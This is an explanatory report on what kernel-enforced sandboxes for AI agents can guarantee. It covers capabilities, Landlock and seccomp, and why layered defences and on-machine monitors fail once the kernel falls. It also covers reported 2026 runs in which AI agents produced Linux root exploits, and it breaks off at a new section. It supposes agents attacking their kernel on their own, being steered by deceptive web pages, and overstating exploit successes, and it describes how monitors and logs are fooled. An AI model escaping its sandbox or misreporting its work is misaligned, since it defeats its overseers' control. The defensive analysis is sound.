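# What Operating-System Security Can Guarantee When the Kernel Is Compromised

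## What does a kernel protect, and how do capabilities work?

An operating system is software that lets many programs share one computer. Its core, the kernel, controls the processor, memory and devices, and stops programs from accessing each other's data. Most other protections depend on the kernel, including user accounts, file permissions and the containers that companies use to run server software. An attacker who can change the kernel's memory, or run code with its privileges, has compromised the kernel and can then change the rules that all other software on the machine must follow.

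This old problem now also arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out until the task is complete. Many agents write and run code, often on a computer that also holds their user's files and passwords. Developers therefore confine them to an agent sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks, programs and credentials the agent and its code can use. In most cases the kernel enforces those restrictions, so the sandbox can be no more secure than the kernel.

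### Processor modes, page tables and system calls

A processor has at least two modes. In privileged mode it carries out every instruction. In ordinary mode it blocks instructions that would change how memory is mapped or control a device directly, and passes control to the kernel if a program attempts one. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), a paper about a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, defines the kernel as the software that runs in privileged mode. The paper notes that nothing can therefore protect the system from a fault in the kernel, and that any single bug there may do arbitrary damage.

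Memory protection works through page tables. Each program has its own virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps a table that maps them to physical memory in blocks called pages, usually of four kilobytes. Each page's entry also records whether the program may write to the page or execute code from it, and whether the page is accessible in ordinary mode at all. The processor checks these entries on every memory access. If no entry in one program's table maps to another program's memory, the first program has no address for that memory. The kernel also uses these entries to block access from ordinary mode to its own memory, where the page tables are stored.

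A program needs a system call, a request to the kernel, to use anything beyond its own memory. It places the arguments and a number identifying the service in the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction. That instruction switches the processor to privileged mode and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel chose when the machine started, so the program can enter the kernel only at that address.

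When a program opens a file on Linux, it supplies a path and specifies whether to read or write. The kernel walks the path folder by folder and checks that the program's user account may pass through each one. It then compares the account with the file's owner, group and permission settings. Other security modules in the kernel may still deny access. If none does, the kernel adds an entry for the open file to a table it keeps for that program and returns a small number, the file descriptor. Later reads and writes use this number, and the kernel does not repeat the permission check. Unlike the page-table check, all of this happens in software, and both the code and the data it compares are in the kernel's memory.

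### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such checks comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumes the attacker is a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. An agent that runs its own code is in much the same position. The study reports a solution called the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to any data, program or device against a list of what that program's user may do.

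Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter a check can defeat it. The system must invoke it on every access; any programs allowed to skip it become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements too. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

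Anderson then compared a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635, with this standard. The machine had a hardware register that confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check in supervisor state, its privileged mode, where most of the operating system ran. Anderson argued that the operating system could not qualify as the reference monitor itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. He was also sceptical of break-in tests as evidence of safety, because a system's security is still unknown after testers fail to break in.

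Linux has the same structure as the system he criticised. Its source code runs to tens of millions of lines, though any one machine loads only part of it. Nearly all the loaded code runs in privileged mode and so belongs to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure can break a given security property. The trusted computing base varies with the property. For the property "the agent's code cannot read my login keys", it includes the processor, the start-up firmware, the whole running kernel with its device drivers, any program that runs as root (the administrator account) and the program that set up the sandbox. A spending limit that a bank enforces on its own servers depends on none of these.

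Anderson's requirements also explain why developers enforce an agent's restrictions in the kernel rather than in the agent software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the software that runs an agent's tools to a kernel, and the tools to system calls. It examines four widely used agents of the OpenClaw type, which are assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. All four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so the check is not tamperproof, because anyone who subverts that code can also reach the rules. The agent's software differs from a kernel here because it has no processor mode of its own to protect it.

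### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Suppose that an agent uses three programs with different needs. A table of who may do what, which the literature calls an access matrix, could look like this:

| | Project folder | Login key | Package server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | read, write | nothing | nothing |
| Installer | read, write | nothing | connect |
| Deployment script | read | read | connect |

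A system can store the table by columns, giving each resource an access control list of those who may use it. Ordinary file permissions are a short form of such a list. The system can instead store the table by rows, giving each program a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it in stated ways.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first designs. In their design, each process (a running program) has a list of capabilities that only the operating system can change. Each entry identifies one object, such as a segment of memory, and the permitted operations, such as read or execute. To use a capability, the process supplies its position in the list, and the operating system looks up the entry. A process can start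 a subordinate process in a sandbox, where the subordinate's list begins empty and the parent can copy into it only capabilities that the parent holds. The first working version, on a small PDP-1 computer at MIT, kept each list inside the process's own address space but blocked the program from reading or changing those locations.

So the program holds only an index to an entry that the kernel keeps. File descriptors work this way too. A program can't gain access to a new file by inventing a descriptor number, because the kernel looks the number up in that program's own table. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists two ways a program can receive a descriptor that someone else opened: it can inherit the descriptor from the process that started it, or another process can explicitly transfer it.

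Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, dispute the conclusion of many textbooks that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent because the rows and columns of the access matrix hold the same information. With an access control list, a program names a resource, usually by a path, and the system separately checks whether the program may use it. A capability combines the name with the right to use the resource. They also observe that access lists in practice distinguish between user accounts but not between running programs, so any program a person starts can normally read everything that person can read. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model of programming languages that the two designs differ fundamentally.

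*The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 paper, illustrates the practical difference with a case from the 1970s. His employer, Tymshare, rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user didn't, so the billing records were lost.

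The obvious fixes all failed. The compiler could not reject file names in other folders, because users had good reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one it was using. Capabilities remove this ambiguity. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler's output there.

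An agent can easily become a confused deputy, since it acts with its user's rights on text that strangers wrote. Capabilities help it less than they helped the compiler, because an agent may properly hold both a private document and a connection to the outside. A deceptive web page may still trick the agent into sending the document over that connection, and the kernel will allow it because each access is authorized. Capabilities do reduce the number of things that can go wrong and make them easier to see. Miller and colleagues show that a program can pass on a capability only to a program it can already reach, and that an owner can keep access revocable by handing out a go-between that forwards requests until the owner switches it off. All of this assumes that the kernel protects the capability lists.

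Linux also uses the word "capability" for part of the root account's power. The flag CAP_NET_ADMIN, for example, lets a process reconfigure network interfaces. Such a flag applies wherever the kernel tests for it and doesn't identify a particular resource, as a capability in this report's sense must. A bearer token is closer to that sense. It is a secret string that a remote service, such as a code-hosting site, accepts as proof of a right from anyone who presents it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a classic survey, defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", and a good token is hard to forge. But the token is plain data in the program's memory, so anyone who reads it can copy it and use it from another computer, whereas a copied descriptor number is useless.

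### What Landlock, seccomp, namespaces and Seatbelt restrict

Landlock is a Linux mechanism that lets a program restrict its own access rights without an administrator. The program lists the kinds of action it wants controlled, adds rules for the exceptions, and applies the result to itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation of the mechanism, describes rules for folders and everything beneath them, for TCP and UDP port numbers and, in the newest version, for Linux privilege flags and namespace types. Programs it starts later inherit the restrictions, and nobody can remove them, only add more. An access succeeds only if every layer of rules and every other check in the kernel allows it. However, the program keeps its access to files it had already opened, and Landlock cannot yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permission settings. The documentation also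 advises programs to skip whatever the running kernel does not support, so the same sandbox may be weaker on an older kernel without any visible error.

Seccomp filters system calls. Salaün compares it to a firewall in an earlier design article, *Landlock*. A filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. It can stop a program from opening any file, but it cannot allow one file and refuse another, because the file's name is in memory that the filter does not read. Seccomp is meant to protect the kernel itself by keeping programs from reaching bugs in the code that handles blocked calls.

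Namespaces change what a process can see. The kernel can give a group of processes a private list of folders, running processes or network devices, and containers consist largely of these private views over one shared kernel. Salaün stresses that namespaces were never meant as access control. A program without privileges can create a user namespace, in which it holds every Linux privilege flag. Those flags count only inside the namespace, but they expose parts of the kernel that the program could not otherwise use. The newest Landlock rules are meant partly to prevent this.

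Seatbelt is the older name of the sandbox in macOS and iOS. A profile, written in a small rule language, specifies which files and network connections a process may use, and identifies files by patterns in their paths. Apple's kernel checks the process against the profile. Seatbelt's effect on files is similar to Landlock's, but Landlock attaches its rules to the folders themselves rather than to the text of a path.

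A Linux sandbox for agents usually layers these mechanisms. A launcher creates namespaces in which only the project folder and the necessary system files appear. It may allow network access only through a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks the names of the sites the agent contacts, since Landlock can restrict ports but not sites. The launcher then sets a switch that stops programs from gaining privileges when they start other programs, applies Landlock rules, installs the seccomp filter and starts the agent's command. On macOS, a single Seatbelt profile provides most of these restrictions. The layers can compensate for a badly written rule in one of them, but not for a compromised kernel, because they are all code and data inside that kernel.

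Products on this foundation often describe themselves as "capability-based". One example is nono, a sandboxing library that uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The developer fills a "capability set" with paths that the program may read, write or execute, then applies it irreversibly. The label is only partly accurate. As in Dennis and Van Horn's design, the rights belong to the running program rather than the user account, and a program cannot give its children more rights than it has. But the agent's code still opens files by name, and every rule applies to every request it makes. Hardy's compiler, placed in such a sandbox with write access to the system folder, would still overwrite the billing file. Landlock is access control that a program can impose on itself. A launcher could come closer to real capabilities if it opened the few files that the agent needs, passed on the descriptors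 and blocked the agent from opening any others. FreeBSD's Capsicum works along these lines, but programs often need substantial redesign to run under it, which Salaün names as its main drawback.

### Two cases

A kernel compromise can concern an agent in two different ways. In the attacking-agent case, the kernel is sound at the start and the agent's code tries to take it over. A malicious software package or a planted instruction may cause the attack, or the model may start it on its own. The sandbox is meant to protect the user and the machine from the agent. Its rules hold until the attack succeeds, and a tight seccomp filter can make success less likely.

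In the hostile-kernel case, an intruder or the operator of a rented server controls the kernel that the agent runs on. The agent may behave well, but its data, credentials and instructions need protection from the software beneath it. Landlock, seccomp, namespaces and Seatbelt don't provide this protection, because they restrict the agent and the attacker runs the code that enforces them. On a shared machine, an attacking agent that takes over the kernel creates this case for every other agent on that machine.

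## Why do the guarantees fail when the kernel is compromised?

Operating-system guarantees are conditional. A promise that an agent cannot read files outside its project folder means that it cannot read them if the kernel behaves as specified. People usually omit this condition because it is true on most machines most of the time.

The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* adds a second condition, that the hardware works to its specification. Given that, it promises that, by default, users without special privileges cannot read each other's memory or alter the kernel's configuration, memory or state. When a processor fails to keep programs apart, the kernel usually tries to limit the damage, but the document describes these measures as best-effort and excludes them from the guarantee. The general form is therefore that property P holds if the hardware and the kernel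 both behave as specified.

A kernel compromise makes the condition false. The conditional statement remains true, but P no longer follows from it. P may still hold, perhaps because the intruder wants something else on the machine, but that depends on what the intruder chooses to do. The machine-checked proof of seL4 has the same conditional form. Klein and colleagues write that everything depends on whether the proof's assumptions are true, and that an attacker would have to look for a weakness in those assumptions.

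### What control of the kernel gives an attacker

The kernel checks what a program may do by reading records in memory, such as capability lists, the user account of each process, sandbox rules and page tables. The kernel must be able to write to these records because it creates them when programs start and updates them as programs run. The code that performs the checks is also in kernel memory. Whoever controls the kernel can therefore grant any right, skip any check and read any program's memory.

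An intruder who controls the kernel can change a page-table entry to open one program's private memory to another. The processor's memory check doesn't prevent this, because it works the same way whether the kernel's normal code or the intruder wrote the entry.

Making the records read-only gives limited protection, because a compromised kernel can still change them. Salaün's *Landlock LSM* (2026), which documents how the kernel implements Landlock, describes a process's rules as immutable once created. Ordinary kernel code respects that, but an intruder's code can ignore it. The kernel can also mark some of its own memory as read-only, but it controls the page tables that hold the mark and can change them back. Only a component outside the kernel's control, such as a hypervisor, could make the mark permanent.

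The same limit applies to capabilities. An attacker who can write to the kernel's capability lists can create a capability for any object on the machine, and the kernel will accept it as genuine.

### An agent with one folder and one host

Suppose an agent may read and write one project folder and contact one host, the package server that supplies its software libraries. Landlock enforces the folder rule. To enforce the host rule, the launcher puts the agent in its own network namespace, where the only way out is a relay program on the same machine. The relay forwards connections only to the package server.

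When the agent opens a file, the kernel looks up the process's credentials, a record of its user account and privileges. The credentials point to the process's Landlock domain, the set of rules in force for it. Each folder rule refers to the kernel's own record of a folder. The kernel checks that every layer of rules permits the access, through a rule on the file itself or on a folder that contains it. If the access succeeds, the kernel stores the granted rights with the open file and checks them for some later operations, such as truncating the file.

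The result depends on the credentials, the rules, the folder records, the rights stored with the open file and the code that compares them. All of these are in kernel memory, and a change to any one can change the result. The other restrictions in such a sandbox depend on kernel data in the same way:

| Restriction on the agent | Kernel data that enforces it | What remains after a kernel compromise |
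|---|---|---|
| Cannot open files outside the project folder | Landlock rules; each file's owner and permission settings | Nothing, except for files encrypted with a key that is never on this machine |
| Can contact only the package server | The network namespace and its routes; page tables that protect the relay's memory | Nothing on this machine; a firewall on another machine still applies |
| Cannot read other programs' memory | Page tables | Nothing, unless the processor keeps that memory from the kernel |
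| Cannot act as another user or as root | Account number and privilege flags in the credentials | Nothing on this machine; remote services still require their own passwords or tokens |
| Cannot make certain system calls | The process's seccomp filter | Nothing; code inside the kernel doesn't need system calls |
| Cannot use more than its share of memory and processor time | Limits and usage counters for its group of processes | The physical capacity of the machine |
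| Leaves a log entry when the kernel denies a request | Logging settings and audit records | Entries already copied to another machine |

This table describes the attacking-agent case, in which the restrictions protect everyone else from the agent. In the hostile-kernel case, the intruder can leave every restriction in place and still read the project folder and copy the token the agent uses to log in to the package server. They can also alter a file's text as the agent reads it, which may change what the language model does next.

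### Degrees of compromise

Some serious flaws give an attacker less than this. An information leak, for example, lets a program read kernel data it should not see. Some leaks reveal only where the kernel's code or data is in memory. The kernel randomizes these locations to make attacks harder, so such a leak makes other attacks easier but does not bypass any restriction by itself. The Linux kernel documentation therefore treats such a leak as a bug to fix, not a vulnerability.

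A leak is much worse if the attacker can choose what to read, because it can then expose other programs' passwords and keys. The agent in the example still could not write outside its folder. But if it read another program's bearer token, it could use that program's rights on a remote service from any computer, without changing anything in the kernel.

Root inside a container often gives an agent much less power than root on the host. If the agent is root only within a user namespace, the kernel still blocks actions that would affect the rest of the machine, such as changing the clock or loading kernel modules, and the agent's Landlock rules still apply. The main risk is that the agent can reach more kernel code. In containers that run without a user namespace, root is the host's root account with some of its powers removed, so a configuration mistake can do more harm.

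Root on the host is the real administrator account. It can normally read every user's files, stop the relay or restart the agent without a sandbox. Linux's developers don't count anything this account does as a breach of the kernel's guarantees. On many systems root can also load a module, which is code that becomes part of the running kernel, and so can do anything the kernel can.

Linux's lockdown feature is meant to preserve that difference. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it blocks the usual ways for root to read or change the running kernel, and allows only modules with a valid signature or equivalent approval. It switches on automatically when certain machines start in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware checks the signature of the software it loads. Under lockdown, an intruder with root can still read the user's project, but must exploit another flaw to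 control the kernel.

Under Salaün's proposed threat model for Landlock (July 2026), a sandboxed process remains bound by Landlock's rules whatever privileges it holds. If the agent's code became root without leaving its sandbox, Landlock should still keep it from opening files outside the project folder. Root privileges might let the code undermine the sandbox through operations that Landlock doesn't cover, so Salaün makes the sandbox's developer responsible for dropping those privileges. If the code gained control of the kernel, however, it could remove the folder rule.

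An attacker who can write to kernel memory has already compromised the kernel, even without being able to run code there. The kernel's checking code can be intact and still give the wrong result if someone has altered the credentials or rules it reads. How much an attacker can do depends on the flaw, which may allow writing only certain values or only to certain locations. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* assumes, in the worst case, that an unprivileged attacker can read and write all of the kernel's memory, and notes that many flaws give less access. It describes protection against root as a more demanding goal, because root can reach far more of the kernel.

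An attacker with kernel code execution can run their own instructions in privileged mode. They can replace the checks, act whenever a program makes a system call, and control devices directly. An attacker who can write anywhere in kernel memory can often gain code execution too. In the folder-and-host example, the two abilities are equally bad because either can remove both restrictions. Code execution makes it easier for the attacker to stay on the machine and hide.

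### Monitors and logs on the same kernel

Many organizations run monitoring software that looks for signs of an intruder. This software gets the list of running processes and the contents of files from the kernel, so an intruder who has compromised the kernel controls the information the software receives.

In *SubVirt*, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) stated the general principle that the side controlling the lower layer of a system has a fundamental advantage, because that layer implements everything visible from the upper layer. For example, the kernel controls a program's view of memory. To test the principle one level below the kernel, they wrote software that installed itself beneath an existing Windows or Linux system. When that system next started, it ran inside a virtual machine that the attacker controlled, and its user would notice few differences.

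The researchers then built several malicious services below the captured system. One recorded keystrokes and required changes to only 60 lines of the virtual-machine software. Another used a 24-line script to search the user's files for passwords and login keys. Neither was visible to security software inside the captured system. The researchers also defeated an existing program that detected virtual machines. Their software recognized the detector as it loaded and supplied the result a physical machine would have given, so the detector ran correctly but reported no virtual machine.

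*SubVirt* is less pessimistic about monitors inside the kernel. If attacker and defender both run in privileged mode, neither has a built-in advantage, and the one who better anticipates the other wins. A modified version of the detector could also have avoided the trick used against it. Such a monitor may catch a careless intruder, but a clean report from it is poor evidence that the kernel is uncompromised, because a competent intruder would make it produce the same report.

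King and colleagues concluded that a detector works best below the attacker's software, for example when the machine starts from a separate disk. They advised unplugging the machine first, because their own software could fake a shutdown and a restart. For detection from above, they suggested timing a task with a clock the attacker can't influence, such as the user's wristwatch. Both methods use evidence that hasn't passed through the attacker's software.

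Logs have the same problem. Landlock can record the requests it denies, but not the ones it allows. If an intruder has removed the folder rule, the agent's next access to a forbidden file succeeds and Landlock doesn't record it, so the intruder doesn't need to edit the log.

Scarab-Runtime, a system for running AI agents on Linux, tries to make its logs tamper-evident by linking the entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a short digest computed from the previous one, so an edited entry no longer matches the digests that follow. But the log is on the same machine by default, and an intruder who controls the kernel can edit an entry and recompute every digest after it. If the digests require a secret key, the intruder can read the key from memory. Checking the chain then reveals the change only if someone saved a recent digest elsewhere. The chain also can't show whether an entry was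 true when the software wrote it.

### Five layers and one kernel

The usual reply is defence in depth, the use of several protections so that the failure of one doesn't expose the system. *Sandboxing Overview*, part of Scarab-Runtime's documentation, for example, describes "five independent, kernel-enforced isolation mechanisms" around every agent and says that bypassing one does not compromise the others.

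Scarab-Runtime's five layers are:

- a check of the agent's declared rights before each tool call
- a seccomp filter on system calls
- an AppArmor profile, which restricts files and network use in much the same way as Landlock
- limits on memory, processor time and open files
- firewall rules that restrict which network addresses the agent can contact

Each agent also runs in its own namespaces. The tool check runs in agentd, the ordinary program that manages the agents, so the kernel doesn't enforce it, and the developers label it "userspace" in their table. But the check still depends on the kernel, which controls agentd's memory.

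Suppose an attack gets past each of five layers with a probability of 1%, and the layers are independent, so the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The chance that all five fail is then 0.01⁵, which is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker can use a flaw in the kernel beneath all five. Let p be the chance of getting past one layer and q the chance of a usable kernel flaw. The chance that every layer fails is then:

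q + (1 − q) × p⁵ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Suppose a system has five layers of protection, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of defeating each one. The chance of defeating all five is one in ten billion. If all five also depend on the same kernel, and the attacker has a 1% chance, q, of compromising it, the total rises to about 1%, a hundred million times higher. When one fault defeats several protections because they depend on the same component, engineers call it a common-mode failure. With one layer the total would be 1.99%, and with two it would be 1.01%. The other three layers together remove only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and no number of further layers can bring the total below q. These percentages are illustrative, and the real value of q depends on how often attackers find usable kernel flaws.

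The figure of one in ten billion would be wrong for Scarab-Runtime even with a perfect kernel, because it assumes that an attack must defeat all five layers. The developers' table lists 14 threats, such as access to forbidden files or contact with unauthorized addresses, and names only one layer as protection against each. If each layer fails 1% of the time, so does the protection against any given threat. An attacker who would settle for getting past any one of the five layers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

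The table somewhat understates the overlap. If an agent asks one of Scarab-Runtime's tools to write a forbidden file, the tool check should refuse. AppArmor should block the agent's own code from writing that file directly, and it is the only protection in that case because direct writes bypass the tool check.

The layers also share other causes of failure. Scarab-Runtime generates the settings for all four kernel layers from one file, the agent's manifest, which declares what the agent may do. A mistake in that file, or in the module that translates it, can therefore loosen several layers at once. The program agentd applies the settings to every agent but isn't subject to them itself, so a flaw in agentd could also affect every layer. Scarab-Runtime's tests check that the kernel mechanisms block what they should, but passing them isn't evidence that the mechanisms fail independently.

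The claim that one bypass leaves the other layers intact is still correct for many faults. According to Salaün, if Landlock merely fails to enforce a rule, ordinary file permissions and other security modules still apply, and only sandboxes that use the affected rule become weaker. But if a flaw in Landlock's code lets a program take over the kernel, Salaün treats it like a flaw in any other kernel code. Defence in depth works against the failure of a single rule, but Scarab-Runtime's developers extend the claim to all five layers without mentioning that those layers share a kernel.

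### How layers make a compromise less likely

So far the calculation has treated q as fixed, but some layers reduce it. Seccomp does this by blocking system calls, so that programs can't reach flaws in the code behind them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF* notes that many system calls go unused for a program's entire lifetime, so a filter can block those without disturbing the program. It also says that filtering "isn't a sandbox", because it doesn't control what a program does with the calls it can still make.

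If a filter blocked access to four-fifths of the flaws an agent could otherwise use, and each flaw were equally likely to be found, q would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. The total risk would also fall to a fifth of its previous value. A sixth independent layer that left q unchanged would reduce the total risk by less than one part in a hundred million. In this calculation, the filter helps mainly by protecting the kernel, on which the other four layers depend.

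Scarab-Runtime gets some of this benefit. Its seccomp filter stops agents from creating new user namespaces, which would give them access to more kernel code. It also blocks the system call that loads a replacement kernel.

But each layer also adds code to the kernel, and that code can contain flaws. Any program may use Landlock, including a malicious one, so Landlock's developers try to limit how much of its code programs can reach. Namespaces can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the agent can create new ones.

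Multiple layers can also help against a limited kernel flaw. An attacker who can change only one kind of record might be able to remove the folder rule but not the network restriction. The attacker would then need a second flaw, or a way to turn the first into full control. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the flaw, so a developer can't assign the added protection a fixed value in advance.

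A filter cannot block the system calls that an agent needs for its work. An agent that only summarizes text needs very few, but a coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs other people's tests, so it needs broad access to the kernel's code for files, memory, processes and networking. Even a carefully written filter leaves flaws in that code exposed to the agent.

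## How likely is a kernel compromise in 2026?

The five-layer calculation used an assumed value of 1% for q, the chance that an attacker can exploit a flaw in the kernel. Nobody has measured q for a typical machine. It depends on how many usable flaws the kernel contains, what it costs to find one, and how quickly the machine's owner installs fixes. During 2026, AI models sharply reduced the cost of finding flaws, though much of the evidence for this comes from the companies that sell the models.

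That evidence mostly concerns local privilege escalation, in which an ordinary program or user gains root or control of the kernel. An attacker on the internet must find a way to run code on the machine before using such a flaw. A coding agent already runs code there, so in the attacking-agent case the attacker can skip that step.

### OpenAI's run of October 2026

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes an automated system that found 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the cost at $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 per flaw. The system ran in mid-October against machines with the latest Linux kernel and the stock desktop version of a common distribution. OpenAI released the system's model as GPT-6 Cyber to a small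 group of vetted customers on 5 November.

Groups of AI agents worked in stages. A Polish report, Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), gives the cost of each:

| Stage | What the agents did | Result | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chose code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security | 5,034 targets with 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code | $3,426 |
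| Search | Looked for flaws in that code | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours | $316,549 |
| Reproduction | Tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours | $73,330 |
| Exploitation | Wrote programs that gain root or leak kernel data | 1,169 root exploits for 948 distinct flaws, and 291 demonstrations of leaks | $775,929 |

Exploitation took nearly two-thirds of the budget and the search about a quarter. The remaining $44,000 or so presumably paid for patches and further checks. An attacker could spend far less, because they can stop at the first exploit that works.

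In the reproduction stage, an agent wrote a test program, ran it on a kernel with a built-in detector for memory errors, and revised the program until it triggered the flaw or the agent ran out of attempts. The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates. OpenAI attributed only 3.1% of these failures, or about 18, to faulty analysis, in which the model mistook sound code for a flaw. Others needed higher privileges, or conditions that the agents couldn't recreate in the time allowed.

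The machines in the exploitation stage had the distribution's standard protections switched on, including random placement of the kernel in memory and processor features that stop the kernel from mistakenly executing or reading a program's memory. The agents still gained root with 1,169 of the 1,238 candidates that had looked suitable (94%), though these protections may deter a human attacker with limited time.

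### Earlier runs and a hardened target

OpenAI had run similar searches in June and July. The June search, with GPT-5.5-Cyber, produced 24 root exploits for Linux. The July search, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 for $513,690, according to Enter.co's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*. OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel that exposes less of its code to attackers.

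| Run | Root exploits | API cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, stock desktop distribution | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,279 |
| Adapted kernelCTF target | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that the October run found more than five times as many flaws as the July run, even though Linux's developers had strengthened the code in the three months between. But OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much in October, which would have bought about 390 exploits at July's cost per exploit. The rest of the increase probably came from a better model, though improvements to the software around it may have contributed.

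The agents found only 21 root exploits in the hardened target in 112 hours, but they spent less than 3% of what the October run cost, and each exploit cost only 23% more. The low count alone is therefore not a strong argument for hardening. A smaller attack surface leaves fewer flaws to find, and the agents may have had little left to search, but the figures don't show how many more exploits they would have found with a larger budget. The figures do suggest that an attacker who needs a single exploit for such a kernel could get one for a few thousand dollars.

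OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have paid for a Linux privilege escalation. At those prices, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. No buyer would pay that, because the prizes reflect how scarce such exploits have been. The comparison is more useful as a rough guide to how much the cost of an exploit has fallen. OpenAI calls its costs a ceiling because it expects better tools to reduce them, but API charges don't include the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results.

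### How reliable are the figures?

OpenAI measured its own model shortly before starting to sell it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says that the report reads like "guerilla marketing" but that the results shouldn't be ignored.

People outside OpenAI had also found many of the flaws, which supports the claim that the flaws are real, but not the claim that each of them leads to root. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, Linux's developers had already fixed 61 of the 948, were preparing patches for 43 more, and were publicly discussing or receiving reports of another 299. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* puts the number of previously unknown flaws at 588, which leaves 360 known ones, or about 38%. The 360 equals the sum of 61 and 299, so OpenAI apparently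 counted a flaw as known if it had been fixed, publicly discussed or reported.

The agents' own reports of success were less reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different, unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. The error matters for counting flaws but would matter less to the machine's owner, since the agents still gained root in those 20 cases.

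The 948 exploits start from an ordinary user's account on a desktop distribution, which supports a wide range of devices, file systems and network features. An ordinary user can reach much of that code, but a sandboxed agent may reach considerably less. The total therefore doesn't show how many exploits would still work behind a strict seccomp filter. The kernelCTF run is the better guide to that case, although it targeted a hardened kernel, not a sandboxed process on a normal kernel.

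Anthropic has reported similar abilities in its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to the company, the model developed local privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help, and many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old. This is again a company's account of its own product, but a second report makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depends on something peculiar to one model.

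### Is an ordinary account now equivalent to root?

OpenAI concludes from its run that, for the near and medium term, anyone with a low-privileged account on a system without the latest patches should be considered to have access "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". If that is right, the owner of an unpatched machine should assume that a determined attacker can use any code an agent runs there to take control of the kernel.

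The data support the claim well for the system OpenAI tested. An attacker with all 948 exploits needs only one that still works. If the owner had fixed 99% of the flaws, nine or ten would remain. A government or a large criminal group could afford the $1.2 million for the whole collection.

OpenAI limits its claim to systems that lack the latest patches, but its agents attacked the latest kernel, so a fully updated machine had the same flaws as the test machine at the time of the run. Ten days later, 299 of those flaws were being discussed publicly but had no finished fix in the main version of Linux, so even an owner who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. Being up to date protects against attackers who depend on published flaws, but it gives little protection against someone with a comparable model and the money to run it.

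In other respects the claim is stronger than the evidence. An attacker would need an exploit that works reliably, without crashing the machine or setting off an alarm, to treat an account as equivalent to root. A count of working exploits doesn't show how many meet those conditions. The model was also unreleased, and OpenAI now limits access to it. Attackers without access may have to wait for a similar model, although OpenAI expects that within a few years even less capable models may be able to write exploits once a flaw is public.

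The claim is also about an ordinary account, and a well-confined agent has less access than that. OpenAI itself recommends more layers of isolation, such as Firecracker, which runs software in microVMs, and gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls in a separate layer of software before they reach the host kernel. That advice would make little sense if every foothold on a machine already gave an attacker control of it.

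### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Three privilege-escalation flaws (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia) became public in April and May 2026 and made the problem familiar well before OpenAI's October run.

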